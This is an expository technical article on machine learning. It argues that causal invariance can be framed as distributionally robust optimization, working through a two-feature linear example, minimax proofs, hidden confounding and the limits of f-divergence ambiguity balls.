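# Causal invariance as a special case of distributionally robust optimization

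## Background: worst-case prediction, interventions and sets of test distributions

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way of making decisions when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. The decision-maker specifies a set of distributions that might occur in use, then picks the decision with the best worst-case expected result over that set. The idea comes from operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

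The relation between a quantity and its direct causes often stays the same under changes that break other correlations, so a predictor built on that relation should keep working after such changes. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) dates this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. The idea is now called causal invariance, and it is a special case of distributionally robust optimization in which the set of test distributions contains every distribution that certain causal changes could produce.

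### Loss, risk and distribution shift

A predictor $f$ takes some features $X$ (the pixels of a photograph, a patient's blood values) and returns a guess $f(X)$ at a target $Y$. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how bad a single guess is. For numerical targets the usual choice is squared error, $(Y-f(X))^2$. The risk of $f$ under a distribution $P$ is its expected loss when the data come from $P$:

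$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Y,f(X))].$$

Standard training minimizes the average loss of $f$ on a sample from $P$. With squared error and a linear $f$, this is ordinary least squares. The guarantees for standard training apply to new data from the same $P$. Under a distribution shift, the model is used on data from a different distribution $Q$, and a small $R_P(f)$ by itself implies nothing about $R_Q(f)$.

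*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard example of a network that has to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture and most of the camel photographs show desert, so the network can reduce its training error by classifying the landscape, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

Real systems have behaved this way. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a commercial image tagger on a photograph of a cow in a pasture, and it returned "cow" with confidence 0.99. For two photographs of cows by the sea, the top five tags included "mammal" for one and no animal for the other. To measure the effect, they trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, taken by camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. The classifier misidentified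 the animal in 19.06% of new images from those locations and 41.04% of images from nine other locations, although the mix of species was similar.

More varied training data had not removed the problem by 2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes a benchmark of 124 kinds of misleading cue, drawn from GPT-4o's wrong answers to questions about images. The best of 15 large vision-language models reached 37.1% accuracy, a figure that is low partly because the questions come from one such model's failures. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of such cues raised accuracy to 78.4%.

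### Why no predictor withstands every shift

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) point out in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that generalization is impossible if the test distribution may be arbitrary. A result in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues shows why. If the set of test distributions contains every distribution over some range of data points, the worst one puts all its probability on the single worst point, so the problem reduces to guarding against that point.

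Suppose, for instance, that $Y$ can lie anywhere between −10 and 10 and that any features can occur with any $Y$. For features $x$, the worst case is the end of the range farthest from $f(x)$, which gives a loss of $(|f(x)|+10)^2$. This loss is smallest when $f(x)=0$, so the fully protected predictor predicts 0 for all features. If $Y$ is unbounded, every predictor has infinite worst-case loss, so worst-case loss cannot distinguish between them.

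The trouble arises even when there is no noise and only a few rules are possible. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees correct yes/no labels on a finite region and must also label everything outside it correctly. The learner knows the true rule is on a short list. For any list of more than two rules on an infinite domain, no amount of training data is enough for every way of splitting the domain into seen and unseen parts. At each point, at least two of any three yes/no rules agree, so by the pigeonhole principle some pair agrees at infinitely many points. A training set drawn from those points cannot distinguish the two rules, however large it is.

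So some assumption has to connect the training data to the data in use. In DRO it enters through one symbol:

$$\min_{f}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Y,f(X))].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the ambiguity set, the set of test distributions we want to protect the predictor against. The supremum (for practical purposes, the maximum) is the worst-case risk of $f$, its largest expected loss over the distributions in $\mathcal{P}$. We can read the formula as a game in which the modeler commits to $f$, and an opponent who knows $f$ then picks the $Q$ in $\mathcal{P}$ that makes the expected loss largest.

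The formula reduces to ordinary training if $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the training distribution, and gives the useless constant above if $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution. The interesting choices lie in between, and they depend entirely on which shifts we assume are plausible. Two people with the same data, loss and class of predictors can choose different sets and get different answers, each correct for the set chosen. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) treats the choice of this set as central to the framework.

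### Mechanisms, interventions and environments

A causal description of shifts starts from a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one per variable, each computing that variable from its direct causes and a noise term. In the notation of *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022),

$$X_i := f_i(\mathbf{PA}_i, U_i),$$

where $\mathbf{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes (the "parents") of $X_i$ and $U_i$ for the noise. The sign := marks an assignment, which runs in one direction only. One cannot solve the equation for a parent and read the result as a causal claim.

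Each equation is called a mechanism, and so is its probabilistic version, the conditional distribution of a variable given its direct causes. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* uses the example of altitude and average temperature at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The joint distributions differ because the two countries have different spreads of altitude. But the distribution of temperature given altitude should be much the same in both, because the same physics produces it. The distribution of altitude given temperature may differ between them, because it depends on how many high stations each country has.

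An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others as they were. It can be drastic, such as fixing a variable at a constant, or mild, such as making a measurement noisier. Correlations alone are not enough to predict an intervention's effect. Suppose two genes correlate equally strongly with a trait, but one directly causes the trait and the other only shares a common cause with it. Scatter plots of each gene against the trait look the same, but only knocking out the first gene changes the trait.

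Causal invariance follows almost directly from the definition. An intervention on variables other than $Y$ leaves the equation for $Y$ unchanged, so the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes stays the same. The causal predictor therefore uses only those direct causes, through the mechanism that generates $Y$. Christiansen and colleagues point out that when an unobserved variable influences both the features and $Y$, an intervention on the features preserves the distribution of $Y$ given the features *and* the hidden variable, but may well change the distribution given the features alone.

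An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a year or an experimental condition. Bühlmann distinguishes the environments in the data from the usually much larger collection in which the predictor has to work. For example, the data may cover ten countries when the predictor has to work in every country, or the economy up to today when it has to work in the economy's future states. The differences between environments need not come from interventions. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) let the possible environments be any collection of distributions with finite second moments (finite averages of squares and products), and make causal assumptions only where they want to interpret the result causally.

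A spurious feature is one that predicts the target in training through a relation that may change at test time. Grass is a spurious feature for "cow". The correlation is real in the training data, but it depends on where people photograph cows, which can change without any change in what a cow looks like. Arjovsky and colleagues add a second environment to their thought experiment to show how this dependence might be detected. If 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the correlation is strong in both countries but differs between them. Shuffling the two collections together, as is common practice, discards the information needed to see that difference.

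### Three kinds of ambiguity set

An f-divergence ball contains all distributions obtained by reweighting the training distribution, up to a limit on how far the weights depart from equality. Kullback-Leibler divergence is one common measure of this departure. Suppose 90 of 100 cow photographs show grass and 10 show a beach. A large enough ball includes the half-and-half mixture, in which each beach photograph counts five times and each grass photograph counts five ninths of a time. No ball of this kind includes cows in snow if the training distribution has none, because reweighting leaves a probability of zero at zero.

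A Wasserstein ball contains all distributions reachable by moving probability mass within a limited transport budget. The transport cost of moving one data point to another determines the ball's shape. These distributions can include new data points. For example, the opponent may change a green background to white if the budget allows it. Whether it does depends on the transport cost of changing the background relative to that of changing the animal. A plain pixel-by-pixel distance does not distinguish between the two.

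An intervention set contains the distributions that permitted interventions can produce in a structural causal model. Defining one means specifying which mechanisms may change and, optionally, by how much. The definition does not depend on distance from the training distribution. As Christiansen and colleagues note, a model can perform well on test distributions in such a set even when they are far from the training distribution under any common metric. Conversely, a distribution very close to the training distribution can fall outside the set if producing it requires changing a mechanism specified as fixed.

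Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) contrast balls with intervention sets in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*. A ball specifies the size of a shift without modeling how the shift arises. A ball large enough to cover the structured shifts that matter may also contain shifts that the system could never generate, while a smaller one may miss some that matter. Intervention sets avoid this mismatch, but they require knowing the relevant causal structure or inferring enough of it from several environments. Shen and colleagues warn that the assumptions this takes are often too strong for real prediction problems.

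### The two-feature example

The smallest case in which all this matters has two features. It is an example from Arjovsky and colleagues with every noise variance set to 1:

$$X_1 := e_1,\qquad Y := X_1+e_Y,\qquad X_2 := Y+e_2,$$

where $e_1$, $e_Y$ and $e_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. So $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. One might think of $X_1$ as exposure to a virus, $Y$ as the severity of the infection and $X_2$ as a thermometer reading.

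Take a linear predictor $b_1X_1+b_2X_2$. Substituting the equations, its error is

$$Y-b_1X_1-b_2X_2=(1-b_1-b_2)X_1+(1-b_2)e_Y-b_2e_2.$$

The three terms are independent and each variable in them has variance 1, so the risk is

$$(1-b_1-b_2)^2+(1-b_2)^2+b_2^2.$$

Setting $b_1=1-b_2$ removes the first term, and the sum of the other two is smallest at $b_2=0.5$. Least squares therefore gives the coefficients (0.5, 0.5), with risk 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

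The causal predictor uses $X_1$ alone, with coefficients (1, 0). Its error is $e_Y$ and its risk is 1, twice that of least squares. The risk is higher because the predictor ignores the thermometer, which carries information about $e_Y$ that the exposure does not.

The weight on the thermometer depends on the training distribution, though. In the original version of the example, $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ both have variance $\sigma^2$, and least squares puts weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$, which is 0.5 at $\sigma^2=1$ and about 0.91 at $\sigma^2=10$. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both cases.

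Suppose someone replaces the thermometers with worse ones. This intervention changes only the last equation, to $X_2:=Y+e_2+n$, where $n$ is independent noise with mean 0 and variance $m$, which we call the shift strength. The last term of the risk becomes $(1+m)b_2^2$, so the risk of least squares is $0.5+m/4$. The causal predictor does not use $X_2$, so its risk stays at 1. The two predictors tie at $m=2$, and the causal predictor has lower risk for any stronger shift.

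The same algebra covers noise in the other two equations:

| Change to the training model | Risk of least squares (0.5, 0.5) | Risk of the causal predictor (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 |
| Noise of variance 2 added to $X_2$ | 1.0 | 1 |
| Noise of variance 10 added to $X_2$ | 3.0 | 1 |
| Noise of variance 10 added to $X_1$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Noise of variance 3 added to $Y$ | 1.25 | 4 |

Extra variation in $X_1$, however strong, harms neither predictor, because $Y$ and $X_2$ move along with it. A change to the mechanism that generates $Y$ harms both, and it harms the causal predictor far more. Each predictor is therefore robust to some changes, and which one is better depends on the changes one expects.

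Suppose that only the thermometers can change. If we are sure that they won't, the ambiguity set contains only the training distribution, and least squares is optimal. If the added noise can be arbitrarily strong, any nonzero weight on $X_2$ makes the worst-case risk unbounded, so the causal predictor is optimal. If the variance of the added noise is at most 2, the coefficients (0.75, 0.25) do better than either, with a worst-case risk of 0.75 compared with 1 for both of the others. The training distribution is the same in all three cases, so no amount of training data can determine which predictor to use, and whoever deploys one must choose the ambiguity set.

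## Stating causal invariance as a worst-case problem

Bühlmann writes causal invariance as a worst-case problem over environments. For a linear predictor with coefficient vector $b$, the problem is

$$\min_b\ \sup_{e\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E\big[(Y^e-b^\top X^e)^2\big],$$

where $X^e$ and $Y^e$ are the features and the target in environment $e$. An environment belongs to $\mathcal F$ if it meets two conditions: it does not act on $Y$ directly, and it does not change the mechanism that computes $Y$ from its direct causes. Everything else may change, by any amount. The solution is then the causal parameter, which is the vector of coefficients in the equation for $Y$, with a zero for every feature that is not a direct cause. In the two-feature example this is (1, 0).

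### Proof for the linear case

Suppose $Y:=\beta^\top X+\varepsilon$, where the entries of $\beta$ are nonzero only for direct causes of $Y$, and $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose also that no hidden variable influences both the features and $Y$.

1. The predictor $\beta$ has error $Y-\beta^\top X=\varepsilon$ in every environment in $\mathcal F$. The two conditions keep the distribution of $\varepsilon$ fixed, so the risk is $\sigma^2$ everywhere, and so is the worst-case risk.
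2. Take any other vector $b$ and let $d=\beta-b$, which is not zero. The error of $b$ is $d^\top X+\varepsilon$. Now consider the intervention that sets all features by hand to $X:=t\,d$ for some number $t$. It overrides the equations for the features, including any effects of $Y$, but leaves the equation for $Y$ alone, so it belongs to $\mathcal F$. The risk of $b$ is then $t^2\|d\|^4+\sigma^2$.
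3. Since $t$ can be as large as we like, the worst-case risk of $b$ is infinite. Only $\beta$ has a finite one.

For least squares in the two-feature example, $d=(0.5,-0.5)$. With $t=10$, the intervention sets the exposure to 5 and the thermometer to −5. Least squares predicts 0 while $Y$ averages 5, so its risk is 25 + 1 = 26. The causal predictor still has risk 1.

Step 1 does not need linearity. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, note that the risk of the causal predictor equals the noise variance whenever $Y$ is any function of its direct causes plus independent noise. Step 1 still assumes that the noise is additive. For instance, if severity varies more among heavily exposed patients, a shift towards heavy exposure raises the risk even though the mechanism is unchanged.

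### From Haavelmo to the minimax theorem

Haavelmo observed in 1943 that direct causes imply invariance. According to Bühlmann, nobody seriously pursued the converse, inferring causes from invariance, until Jonas Peters and colleagues did in 2016. Their procedure, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of features for invariance across the observed environments and keeps the features shared by all the subsets that pass. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, every feature it keeps is a direct cause.

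That procedure does not use worst-case risk. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) introduced it by proving that prediction from an invariant set of features is optimal against an adversary. *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View* (Meinshausen, 2018) then made the connection its main topic. A tutorial on that paper, *01 - From causal inference to out-of-distribution generalization simulation* (2023), takes the ambiguity set to be all distributions that arise from setting $X$ to a fixed value. The worst-case risk is then the noise variance for the causal coefficients and infinite for any others, as in the proof above.

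That proof relies on unrealistic environments, such as heavy exposure combined with an extremely low temperature. The theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues does not need them, and it also covers nonlinear predictors. Let $S$ be a subset of the features, and let the ambiguity set contain every distribution in which $Y$ given $X_S$ has the same distribution as in training, subject to a technical condition on densities. Then $f_S(x)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X_S=x_S]$ has the smallest worst-case risk among continuous predictors.

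To see why, let $Q$ be any distribution in the set. Let $P$ be the distribution that keeps the joint distribution of $X_S$ and $Y$ but draws the remaining features independently of both. $P$ is also in the set. Under $P$ the remaining features don't help predict $Y$, so no predictor has lower risk than $f_S$. Because $f_S$ doesn't use those features, it has the same risk under $P$ as under $Q$. Every other predictor therefore has at least as much risk under $P$ as $f_S$ has under $Q$. Since $Q$ was arbitrary, no predictor has lower worst-case risk over the set than $f_S$.

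In the two-feature example with $S=\{X_1\}$, $P$ describes broken thermometers whose readings have the same mean (0) and variance (3) as before but are unrelated to the patient. Least squares has risk 2 under $P$, and the causal predictor has risk 1. Each variable on its own has the same distribution as in training, so a shift can make least squares do worse than the causal predictor without involving extreme values.

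The theorem holds for any $S$, causal or not, and each choice of $S$ comes with its own ambiguity set. If the noise in the two-feature example is Gaussian, three choices give three predictors:

| What stays as in training | Best predictor | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution of $Y$ | (0, 0) | 2 |
| The distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$ and $X_2$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

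So least squares is a minimax solution too, as *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) also notes. Causal knowledge adds a reason to believe one row of the table over another. If the interventions do not target $Y$, the second row holds. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that training data cannot test this belief, since it concerns the test distribution.

The same paper also gives a partial justification for the invariant predictor based on average rather than worst-case risk. It uses a model where the coefficient linking $Y$ to its effect is drawn afresh for each environment. If the coefficients have mean zero, the invariant predictor's average risk over new environments is no higher than that of pooled least squares. If the mean is nonzero, this holds only when the coefficients vary enough.

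### Hidden variables and restricted interventions

Christiansen and colleagues let a hidden variable influence both the features and $Y$. Write $Y:=f(X)+\xi$, where $\xi$ has mean zero and collects the noise and the hidden variable's contribution, so that $\xi$ and $X$ may be correlated. The risk of a predictor $g$ under an intervention $i$ on the features is

$$\mathbb E_i[(f(X)-g(X))^2]+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)+2\,\mathbb E_i[\xi\,(f(X)-g(X))].$$

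The causal function $f$ always has risk $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$. Another predictor can have lower risk only if the last term is negative, because the other two cannot be. The two-feature example fits this form if we treat $e_Y$, which influences both $Y$ and $X_2$, as the hidden variable. For least squares on the training distribution, the three terms are 0.5, 1 and −1.

Christiansen and colleagues call an intervention confounding-removing if it makes the features independent of the hidden variable. Under such an intervention the last term vanishes, so no predictor has risk below $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$. Including one such intervention in the ambiguity set is therefore enough to make the causal function a minimax solution. For example, (1, 0) is already the solution when the set contains only the training distribution and the broken-thermometer distribution.

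Interventions that only add noise to the features leave the confounding in place. Christiansen and colleagues prove that, under such interventions, the causal function is the unique solution among linear predictors if the features' variability can grow without bound in every direction. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-feature example, unlimited noise on $X_2$ alone leaves the variance of $X_1$ at 1 but still forces $b_2=0$, and the remaining risk, $(1-b_1)^2+1$, is smallest at $b_1=1$.

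When neither condition holds, the minimax solution can differ from the causal function, but only by a bounded amount. If $g$ has worst-case risk no higher than that of $f$, the mean squared difference $D$ between their predictions is at most $4\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$ under every intervention in the set. This follows from the formula above, where the difference raises the risk of $g$ by $D$ and the last term can lower it by at most $2\sqrt{D\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The increase is larger than the maximum reduction once $D$ exceeds $4\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$.

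It also matters which features the interventions can change. If only the exposure may change, least squares, which uses the thermometer, still predicts better than the causal predictor, which ignores it. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example, in which a model predicts skin cancer for a population whose skin tone differs from that of the training population. The model has to drop any symptom that depends on skin tone, but it can keep a symptom that arises in the same way in both populations, and doing so may improve the prediction.

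Kühne and colleagues turn this into a general rule, which is to discard the effects of $Y$ that interventions can act on, along with everything downstream of them, and keep the informative features among the rest. The resulting set, the stable blanket, is invariant, and its predictor has risk no higher than the causal predictor's under any permitted intervention. Their setting is a game in which people respond to a published predictor. For example, an insurer prices car policies using the number of safety features and the car's color, and drivers then choose cars that lower their premiums. The drivers are not trying to maximize the insurer's error, but the worst-case risk bounds that error whatever their goal.

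The stable-blanket predictor is not always minimax optimal. Kühne and colleagues prove optimality under extra conditions and give counterexamples where those conditions fail. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) finds that using every stable feature can be worse than using only some of them. This is consistent with the theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, because the theorem's ambiguity set always contains the distribution in which the discarded features are pure noise, but the interventions possible in a given causal model may be unable to produce that distribution.

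### Shifts of limited strength

Return to the case in which only the thermometers change, through added noise of variance at most $m$. The risk under the strongest permitted shift is

$$(1-b_1-b_2)^2+(1-b_2)^2+(1+m)b_2^2.$$

This is also the worst-case risk, because more noise never lowers the risk. Setting $b_1=1-b_2$ removes the first term. The derivative of the rest is zero when $(1+m)b_2=1-b_2$, which gives

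$$b_1=\frac{1+m}{2+m},\qquad b_2=\frac{1}{2+m},\qquad \text{worst-case risk}=\frac{1+m}{2+m}.$$

At $m=2$ these formulas give the coefficients (0.75, 0.25) from the earlier comparison. For noise of this kind, the causal predictor is optimal only in the limit of unbounded shifts. At any finite shift strength, its worst-case risk exceeds the minimum by $1/(2+m)$.

The saving depends on having the right $m$. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a minimax solution does at least as well as the causal function, in the worst case, as long as the real interventions lie inside the assumed set. Outside the set it can do worse by any margin. In the example, a predictor tuned to strength $m$ meets noise of variance $m'$ with risk $\big((1+m)^2+1+m'\big)/(2+m)^2$, which reaches 1 at $m'=2m+2$:

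| Assumed strength $m$ | Best coefficients | Worst-case risk if $m$ is right | Real strength at which the causal predictor draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 | 6 |
| 10 | (0.92, 0.08) | 0.92 | 22 |
| Unlimited | (1, 0) | 1 | – |

The margin for error is fairly wide, because someone who plans for $m=2$ still beats the causal predictor when the real shift is more than twice that.

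Kostin and colleagues report that, on realistic benchmarks, ordinary training often outperforms methods that look for invariant predictors. They give two reasons. The available environments are usually not enough to identify the invariant features, and even when they are, those features may predict weakly on the test distribution. Given the table, we would expect the second problem whenever real shifts are moderate. A few labeled examples from the test distribution can help to choose between candidate predictors, but only if the candidates' risks differ enough. With $n$ examples, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate unless the gap is at least of order $1/n$.

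Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) observe in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* that existing causal methods had guarantees for limited shifts only in the linear case.

### Interventions on the target

All of these results assume that nothing intervenes on $Y$. Suppose instead that a new virus strain makes severity less predictable, adding noise of variance $s$ to $Y$ itself, while the thermometers may also get noise of variance $m$. The risk becomes

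$$(1-b_1-b_2)^2+(1+s)(1-b_2)^2+(1+m)b_2^2,$$

and the best weight on the thermometer is $b_2=(1+s)/(2+s+m)$, again with $b_1=1-b_2$.

If only $Y$ changes ($m=0$), the best predictor tends to $(0, 1)$ as $s$ grows without limit. This predictor uses only the thermometer and ignores the exposure, the reverse of the causal predictor. The error of $(0, 1)$ is $-e_2$ however $Y$ changes, so its risk stays at 1, while the causal predictor's risk grows as $1+s$. If both kinds of noise can reach the same strength $k$, the best predictor is least squares, with worst-case risk $(1+k)/2$. If both are unlimited, every linear predictor has infinite worst-case risk.

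Some violations can be detected from the observed data. If the observed environments act on $Y$ directly then, under a standard assumption linking independence in the data to the causal graph, Bühlmann shows that no subset of features is invariant. With enough data, invariant causal prediction then rejects every subset and returns no causes. A violation that first occurs after deployment can't be detected this way. Interventions on a hidden cause of $Y$ also break invariance, since they change the distribution of $\xi$. Anchor regression allows environments to act on both $Y$ and its hidden causes, provided the shifts are of limited strength.

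### Three meanings of "special case"

The claim that causal invariance is a special case of DRO can mean three different things, and they are not equally true.

The worst-case formulation of causal invariance is by definition an instance of DRO if DRO covers every problem that minimizes a supremum of risk over a set of distributions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses "robust optimization" in this broad sense, applying it to f-divergence balls, Wasserstein balls and mixtures of training environments. Sola and colleagues use "DRO" more narrowly, contrasting causal methods, whose ambiguity set comes from the data, with traditional DRO, where the modeler specifies the set in advance.

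The intervention set is not one of the usual balls around the training distribution. Unlimited noise on $X_2$ produces distributions arbitrarily far from the training distribution in both Kullback-Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance, so no finite ball contains them all. Even if the noise variance is capped at $m$, every ball also contains distributions that the interventions cannot produce. For example, raising every patient's severity by 0.01 without changing the features moves the distribution only a tiny Wasserstein distance but changes the mechanism for $Y$. Giving slightly more weight to patients who are sicker than their exposure predicts also changes the mechanism, while keeping the distribution within a Kullback-Leibler ball.

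One can always define a distance that makes the statement true. Let the distance from the training distribution be $m$ for the distribution obtained by adding noise of variance $m$ to $X_2$, and infinite for every other distribution. The shifts of strength up to $m$ then form a ball, but only because the distance already encodes the causal assumption.

**The intervention set has the same minimizer as some other set.** This can be true even when the sets have little in common. Four sets so far have the minimizer (1, 0): all settings of the features by hand, all distributions that preserve $Y$ given $X_1$, unlimited noise on the thermometers, and the two-member set with the broken thermometers. The worst-case risk of (1, 0) is 1 in all four. A ball could in principle have the same minimizer without containing the same distributions, but this would need a separate proof for each ball, loss and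 class of predictors.

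## Using f-divergence balls, and what they ignore

In the two-feature example with Gaussian noise, least squares minimizes the worst-case risk over f-divergence balls of every radius, so none of them yields the causal predictor. This is because the worst-case risk over such a ball depends only on how the losses are distributed in training, and that distribution carries no information about which variable causes which.

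### Definition and two common cases

Write $L(z)$ for the weight that a distribution $Q$ gives to a data point $z$ relative to the training distribution $P$, so that $L(z)=2$ means the point is twice as likely under $Q$. An f-divergence is the average of a penalty on these weights,

$$D_f(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_P[f(L)],$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. The ball of radius $r$ contains every $Q$ with $D_f(Q\|P)\le r$.

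Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence has $f(t)=t\log t$, so it equals $\mathbb E_Q[\log L]$. Chi-square divergence has $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, so it is the variance of the weights. In the earlier cow example, the half-and-half mixture of beach and grass photographs has a KL divergence of 0.51 and a chi-square divergence of 1.78.

### The KL dual

The worst-case risk is a maximum over infinitely many distributions, but for KL divergence it reduces to a minimum over a single number $\lambda$. Let $\ell$ be the loss of a fixed predictor at a random data point.

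1. For any $\lambda>0$, define a distribution $Q_\lambda$ by the weights $L_\lambda=e^{\ell/\lambda}/\mathbb E_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$. The denominator makes the weights average to 1.
2. Take logarithms and average over any other distribution $Q$. Rearranging gives
$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\lambda)+\lambda\log\mathbb E_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}].$$
3. If $Q$ is in the ball, the first term is at most $\lambda r$. The second is never positive, because KL divergence is never negative. So $\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\le\lambda r+\lambda\log\mathbb E_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$.
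4. Now choose $\lambda$ so that $\mathrm{KL}(Q_\lambda\|P)=r$. Then $Q_\lambda$ is itself in the ball, and for $Q=Q_\lambda$ the bound holds with equality.

The result is the KL dual, which Kuhn and colleagues derive from Lagrangian duality:

$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda>0}\big\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\mathbb E_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]\big\}.$$

The worst-case distribution therefore reweights each example by $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, up to a constant. An example whose loss is higher by $\lambda$ counts about 2.7 times as much. A larger radius means a smaller $\lambda$ and more extreme weights. If the loss has such heavy tails that $\mathbb E_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$ is infinite for every $\lambda$, the worst-case risk is infinite too.

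For chi-square divergence, the weights grow linearly with the loss. The average loss under $Q$ exceeds the average under $P$ by the covariance of $L$ and $\ell$, which is at most $\sqrt r$ times the standard deviation of $\ell$. So the worst-case risk is the mean loss plus $\sqrt r$ standard deviations. *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) notes that this formula requires all the resulting weights to be nonnegative.

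Training can alternate between the two players. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a family of balls that includes chi-square. On their larger datasets, they find the worst-case weights for the current model by bisection, take a gradient step on the weighted loss, and repeat.

The opponent needs only the losses to choose the weights, so two patients with the same loss get the same weight, whether the error came from a faulty thermometer or an unusually severe infection. f-divergence balls also ignore the direction of causation, as reversing the arrows in the two-feature example shows. Let $X_2$ have variance 3, $Y:=\tfrac23X_2$ plus noise of variance 2/3, and $X_1:=\tfrac12Y$ plus noise of variance 1/2. With Gaussian noise, this system has the same joint distribution as the original, so it has the same f-divergence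 balls and the same robust predictors. But its causal predictor is (0, 2/3) instead of (1, 0).

### A KL ball around the two-feature example

Suppose we want protection against thermometers with added noise of variance 2. To find the radius we need, we can compute the KL divergence one mechanism at a time and add up the results. Only the equation for $X_2$ changes, and its noise variance rises from 1 to 3. For Gaussian noise this costs

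$$\tfrac12(3-1-\ln 3)=\tfrac12(2-\ln3)\approx0.45.$$

A ball of that radius also contains distributions that change the mechanism for $Y$, which causal invariance holds fixed. Tripling the variance of the noise in $Y$ gives the same divergence of 0.45. Lowering the effect of $X_1$ on $Y$ from 1 to $a$ gives a divergence of $(1-a)^2/2$, so the effect can fall to about 0.05, which almost removes the link between exposure and severity.

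| Distribution at KL divergence 0.45 | Risk of least squares (0.5, 0.5) | Risk of the causal predictor (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance of $X_2$ rises from 1 to 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Effect of $X_1$ on $Y$ falls from 1 to 0.05 | 0.73 | 1.90 |
| Noise variance of $Y$ rises from 1 to 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Noise in $Y$ and $X_2$ has variance 2 each and correlation −0.5 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

The third row is the worst case in the ball for the causal predictor, and the fourth is the worst case for least squares. In the fourth, patients who are sicker than their exposure predicts tend to have thermometers that read too low. No independent change to the three noise terms could produce this pattern.

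Both worst-case risks are three times the training risk, as they are for every linear predictor. A linear predictor's error is Gaussian with mean 0 and some variance $v$. Weighting by the exponential of the squared error keeps the error distribution Gaussian and raises only its variance, which triples at a radius of 0.45 (the matching $\lambda$ is $3v$). *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of $\mathcal{H}_2$ Synthesis* (2026) shows more generally, for control problems, that when the center is a zero-mean Gaussian and the loss is quadratic, the worst case in a KL ball is another zero-mean Gaussian.

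A larger radius raises the factor above 3, so the ranking of the predictors stays the same, with least squares first. Duchi and Namkoong prove that this ranking holds for every f-divergence ball when the features and the target are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The least-squares error has the smallest variance, so it is the least likely to exceed any given threshold, and no reweighting by loss can reverse that order.

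A modeler who picks this ball to guard against worse thermometers therefore gets the same predictor as ordinary training. Under the shift the modeler feared, that predictor has a risk of 1.0, whereas the coefficients (0.75, 0.25) would have had a risk of 0.75.

More features make the mismatch worse. With ten thermometers that each acquire independent noise of variance 2, the radius has to be 4.5. A ball that large also contains distributions in which the noise variance of $Y$ is about 12.5 times its original value. Shen and colleagues likewise warn that predictions based on a ball can be overly conservative, especially in high dimensions. A separate divergence limit for each mechanism would stop the opponent from using the divergence allowed for the thermometers to change $Y$ instead, but setting these limits requires the causal graph.

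The choice of divergence also matters. The chi-square divergence of the noisier thermometers is infinite once the added variance reaches 1, because the weights grow too fast in the tails to have a finite variance. A chi-square ball of any radius therefore excludes the shift of variance 2.

### Shifts outside the training support

KL and chi-square divergence are infinite whenever $Q$ gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under $P$. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this holds for every f-divergence whose $f$ grows faster than linearly. Total variation distance, whose $f$ grows only linearly, allows $Q$ to give some probability to such events, but most work on total variation balls adds a constraint that forbids this.

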